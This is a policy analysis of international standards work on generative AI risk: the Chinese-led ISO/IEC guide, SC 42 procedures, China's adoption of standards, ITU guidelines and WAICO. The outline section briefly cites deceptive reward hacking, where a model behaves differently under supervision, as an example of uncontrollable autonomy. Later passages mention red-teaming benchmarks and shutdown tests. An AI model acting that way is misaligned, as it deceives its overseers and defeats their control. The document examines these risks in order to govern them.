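The idea began as a Chinese proposal. SAC's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024), dated 8 April, named An Qing of Alibaba as project leader. It argued that existing standards on AI risk and AI management did not address the particular risks of generative AI or make clear who was responsible for them. For the formal ballot, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal* (2024) listed the subcommittee, rather than China, as proposer, with an ANSI contact, though An remained project leader. This suggests that other members had already accepted the idea.

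The vote ran from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025, and the project began on 12 February, according to DIN, the German standards body. The work takes place in the trustworthiness group, whose convenor in 2024 came from Ireland's national body. The committee draft was due in August 2025, but members began to consider it only on 8 May 2026, according to the project page of ISS, Serbia's standards institute. That is the latest stage publicly recorded. The original plan allowed 17 months from the committee draft to publication. If the remaining work takes as long, the guide will appear in about October 2027 instead of January 2027.

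In November 2026, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua called the project the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. It said that China was writing the text with "several countries", without naming them. At least five members must have offered experts, because the rules for new projects require it. But the text will be a technical specification, not a full standard. Whether it is the first depends on how one defines governance, since the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, was working on security guidelines for generative AI services at around the same time.

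#### What the outline covers

The project group's outline of June 2024, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, has eight objectives. Several are familiar from Chinese and foreign rules, including privacy, fairness, accuracy and resistance to attacks. Two of them bear directly on frontier risk:

- Human autonomy includes avoiding "uncontrollable model autonomy". One example is deceptive reward hacking, in which a model learns to behave differently when people are supervising it. Another is a model that changes its own future inputs, as a recommendation system might by gradually making its users' tastes more predictable.
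- Avoiding catastrophic threats includes considering whether a system makes it easier to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or to carry out cyberattacks.

The outline appeared a month after TC260 left such dangers out of its draft standard for generative AI services. An Alibaba engineer was therefore leading international work on risks that the national committee had just dropped. The most likely explanation is that a vague entry in the national standard could delay a launch, while one in an international guide places no burden on anyone.

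The outline was vague. It told organisations to "fully consider" the effect on access to weapons information but gave no test for it. The headings for analysing and treating risks took up about two pages. The working group has since had two years to fill them in, so the committee draft should be much more detailed.

Experts from other countries should look carefully at how the outline assigns responsibility. It says that malicious users are hard to manage at the level of the model, and that the companies providing platforms, services or products should manage them instead. This is reasonable for a chatbot, whose operator can close an abusive account, but it fails for an open-weight model, which people can run without a provider. Alibaba publishes many such models and would benefit from a guide that puts the duty on somebody else. That doesn't prove a bad motive, since engineers at any company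 tend to see responsibility from their own company's position.

#### The disagreement over a Chinese version

Committee members' comments are generally not public, so the lack of a public dispute over the guide is weak evidence of agreement. The clearest known disagreement is about what China will do with the text.

SESEC's observer attended the Chinese mirror committee's December 2025 discussion of a national standard on the same subject. The main drafters came from Alibaba Cloud and had also contributed to the international guide. They planned to borrow its framework but thought its technical content was unlikely to work in China without substantial changes. Their version would therefore not count as an adoption of the ISO text, even a modified one. Many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard before the international guide was finished, partly to gain a first-mover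 advantage.

Sun, by contrast, said in November that China keeps its domestic and international standards compatible. Both statements could be true if compatibility means a shared structure. A developer selling in Germany and China could then use the same headings for both assessments but might have to do much of the work twice.

### What international standards can carry

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, shows what SC 42 does well. It sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and correction of mistakes. An independent certifier can visit a company, read its records and interview its staff. This requires the certifier and the company to settle no political questions and hardly any about what a model can do.

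Countries have found it easy to adopt. Britain took it over as a national standard in January 2024, and China issued it as GB/T 45081-2024. They have treated texts about particular risks differently:

| International text | Subject | Britain or Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management systems | Britain adopted it unchanged | Adopted it unchanged |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | AI risk management | Europe adopted it unchanged | Wrote its own standard, which draws on it |
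| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Generative AI risks | Not yet published | Planned its own version before publication |

iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) lists the European edition of the risk management standard as identical to the original. China's counterpart, GB/T 46347-2025, follows the international description of the process but adds its own risk levels and a method of calculating them, SESEC reported. With only three texts to compare, any pattern is tentative. Still, China seems happy to share procedures and more inclined to write its own rules when a document names risks or grades them.

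China Daily's *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* (2026) gives the share of international standards that China has converted into domestic ones. That figure covers every industry, so it does not show whether China will adopt international standards on AI. A country can accept nearly all international standards for goods such as screws and shipping containers and still reject one on chatbot content.

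There is no agreed international test for frontier risk. SC 42 has begun a series on AI testing, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* gives an overview of general testing techniques and how to use them over a system's life. In April 2026 Singapore proposed another part, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI. It focuses on benchmarks and red-teaming, according to Indiplomacy (2026).

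Singapore's proposal could make test results easier to compare. One laboratory might report that a model resisted 95 per cent of attacks, while another reports 60 per cent. The first may have tried each attack once, while the second tried each one twenty times and counted the model as failing if any attempt worked. A standard could require both to report the number of attempts, the model version and the tools available to the attacker, without having to define a safe score.

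That last question is much harder for SC 42. Governments that disagree about how much risk to accept would have to agree on a threshold for help with biological weapons, and companies whose products would fail would probably have to agree too. The test questions would have to stay secret, which would be difficult for a committee that circulates drafts to dozens of countries. A procedure that takes two or three years is also unsuitable for a fixed set of questions, because new models would soon make them too easy.

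Loss of control is a more promising subject for standards. One of the Chinese-led technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), covers the controllability of automated AI systems, including how control passes between a system and a person. China has already shown that it will lead work on the subject, and SC 42 could add a shutdown test. The members could agree on how to run the test and let each government choose its own pass rate.

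ISO does not inspect companies, so a regulator, a customer or a certifier would have to require the test, however good the method is.

### The International Telecommunication Union

Governments are the most important members of the ITU, but companies and universities can also join and propose work. Its standards branch had published more than 120 AI-related standards by April 2025, according to the World Internet Conference survey. They cover topics from telecommunications networks to smart cities and deepfakes. The branch approves ordinary technical texts through a fast online procedure and uses a slower one, involving member states, for texts with regulatory implications.

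ITU's *Security guidelines for generative artificial intelligence application service* is going through the slower approval process. It lists China, Alibaba, China Unicom and Soonchunhyang University in South Korea as supporters. On 10 June 2026 the responsible study group "determined" the text, meaning that the group judged it ready for consultation with member states. A single government can block final approval by opposing it.

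That requirement protects countries from a text they dislike, but it makes the ITU a poor place to agree on anything controversial. The ITU is better suited to practical security guidance and to letting Chinese telecommunications companies make proposals directly.

### WAICO

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Besides China, the reported founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) describes WAICO as mainly an effort to build infrastructure and skills in developing countries. Xi Jinping announced 5,000 training places for people from those countries over five years.

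WAICO does not yet have a visible role in technical standards. Graylin was still waiting for its first substantive work programme after the conference, and no standard, safety test or technical committee of its own seems to have appeared by early December. WAICO is also separate from the conference at which it was launched. On 17 July a forum there began work on global guidelines for AI-controlled machines in industry, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins at 2026 World* (2026). Calling these guidelines global does not give them the standing of an ISO text.

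WAICO could still affect standards indirectly. The World Internet Conference survey found that many developing countries, short of money and specialists, prefer to import international standards or another economy's. If WAICO's members get their training, computers and testing tools from China, Chinese national standards may come with them, without any vote in SC 42. A possible early example is a Malaysian company that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's models, described in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report (Yao Xu, 2026).

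Yao presents WAICO as a platform for countries that have had little say in AI governance, and warns that diverging standards make cooperation harder for smaller states. Graylin agrees with critics that the intention behind WAICO is competitive, but thinks its actual programme resembles what the United Nations wants to do for developing countries. He recommends that Western governments take part as observers and help with evaluation standards. This seems sensible, since they would learn early if WAICO started to write tests, and would have little influence over those tests from outside.

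### Standards as a source of advantage

Western officials often worry that China uses international standards to help its companies or spread its political preferences. Good evidence supports the commercial concern. SESEC concluded that the mirror committee's work makes AI standards a core instrument of industrial policy, aimed at making the domestic industry self-sufficient and influencing global norms. The committee's plan for 2026 included closer ties with foreign standards bodies, partly to create opportunities for Chinese products. A CESI official told the committee's members that China was moving towards a "closed-loop" system in which chips, models and even testing methods would all be domestic. Other countries could fairly ask why they should adopt Chinese methods if China is trying to stop depending on theirs.

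Foreign companies have less influence on Chinese standards than Chinese participants have on international ones. Siemens was the only foreign company that helped draft the first two parts of China's national standard on large models, published in 2025.

There is less evidence of political influence. One objective in the outline of the generative AI guide is for output to match "mainstream social values", which a Chinese regulator could easily read as support for censorship. The phrase "societal safety and stability" also appears, but the examples given with it are weapons information and cyberattacks. The outline's other aims include avoiding "value lock-in" and producing output that reflects the various preferences in a society, which would be odd aims for a text meant to export one government's opinions. Other members can ask the group to delete the phrase about mainstream values, and probably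 should, because no tester could apply it consistently across countries.

There is some evidence that the guide is not a commercial trick. The SAC declared on its form that there were no known patents on the project, so Alibaba apparently did not expect licence fees from it. An American body runs the secretariat, and no draft can pass on China's vote alone.

Other governments also pursue advantage through standards. The American standards agency, NIST, has worked to get its AI risk management framework into international standards, and in 2025 it began writing early drafts on AI testing that could feed into ISO and IEC work. Britain's 2021 AI strategy made influence over global standards a national aim. China differs mainly in how closely the state organises its companies' participation, which matters most when experts from those companies all defend the same position. With 155 registrations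 across the working groups, they can do so in many groups at once.

The best protection is for other countries to send people who know the subject. In Britain, BSI invites comments on the generative AI guide through its committee, and Germany has a group that follows the same project. A specialist in either country could propose a sentence requiring anyone who publishes a model's weights to test the model for dangerous misuse first. The working group would have to answer that comment, and if Alibaba's engineer objected, they would have to explain why to colleagues from the other countries.
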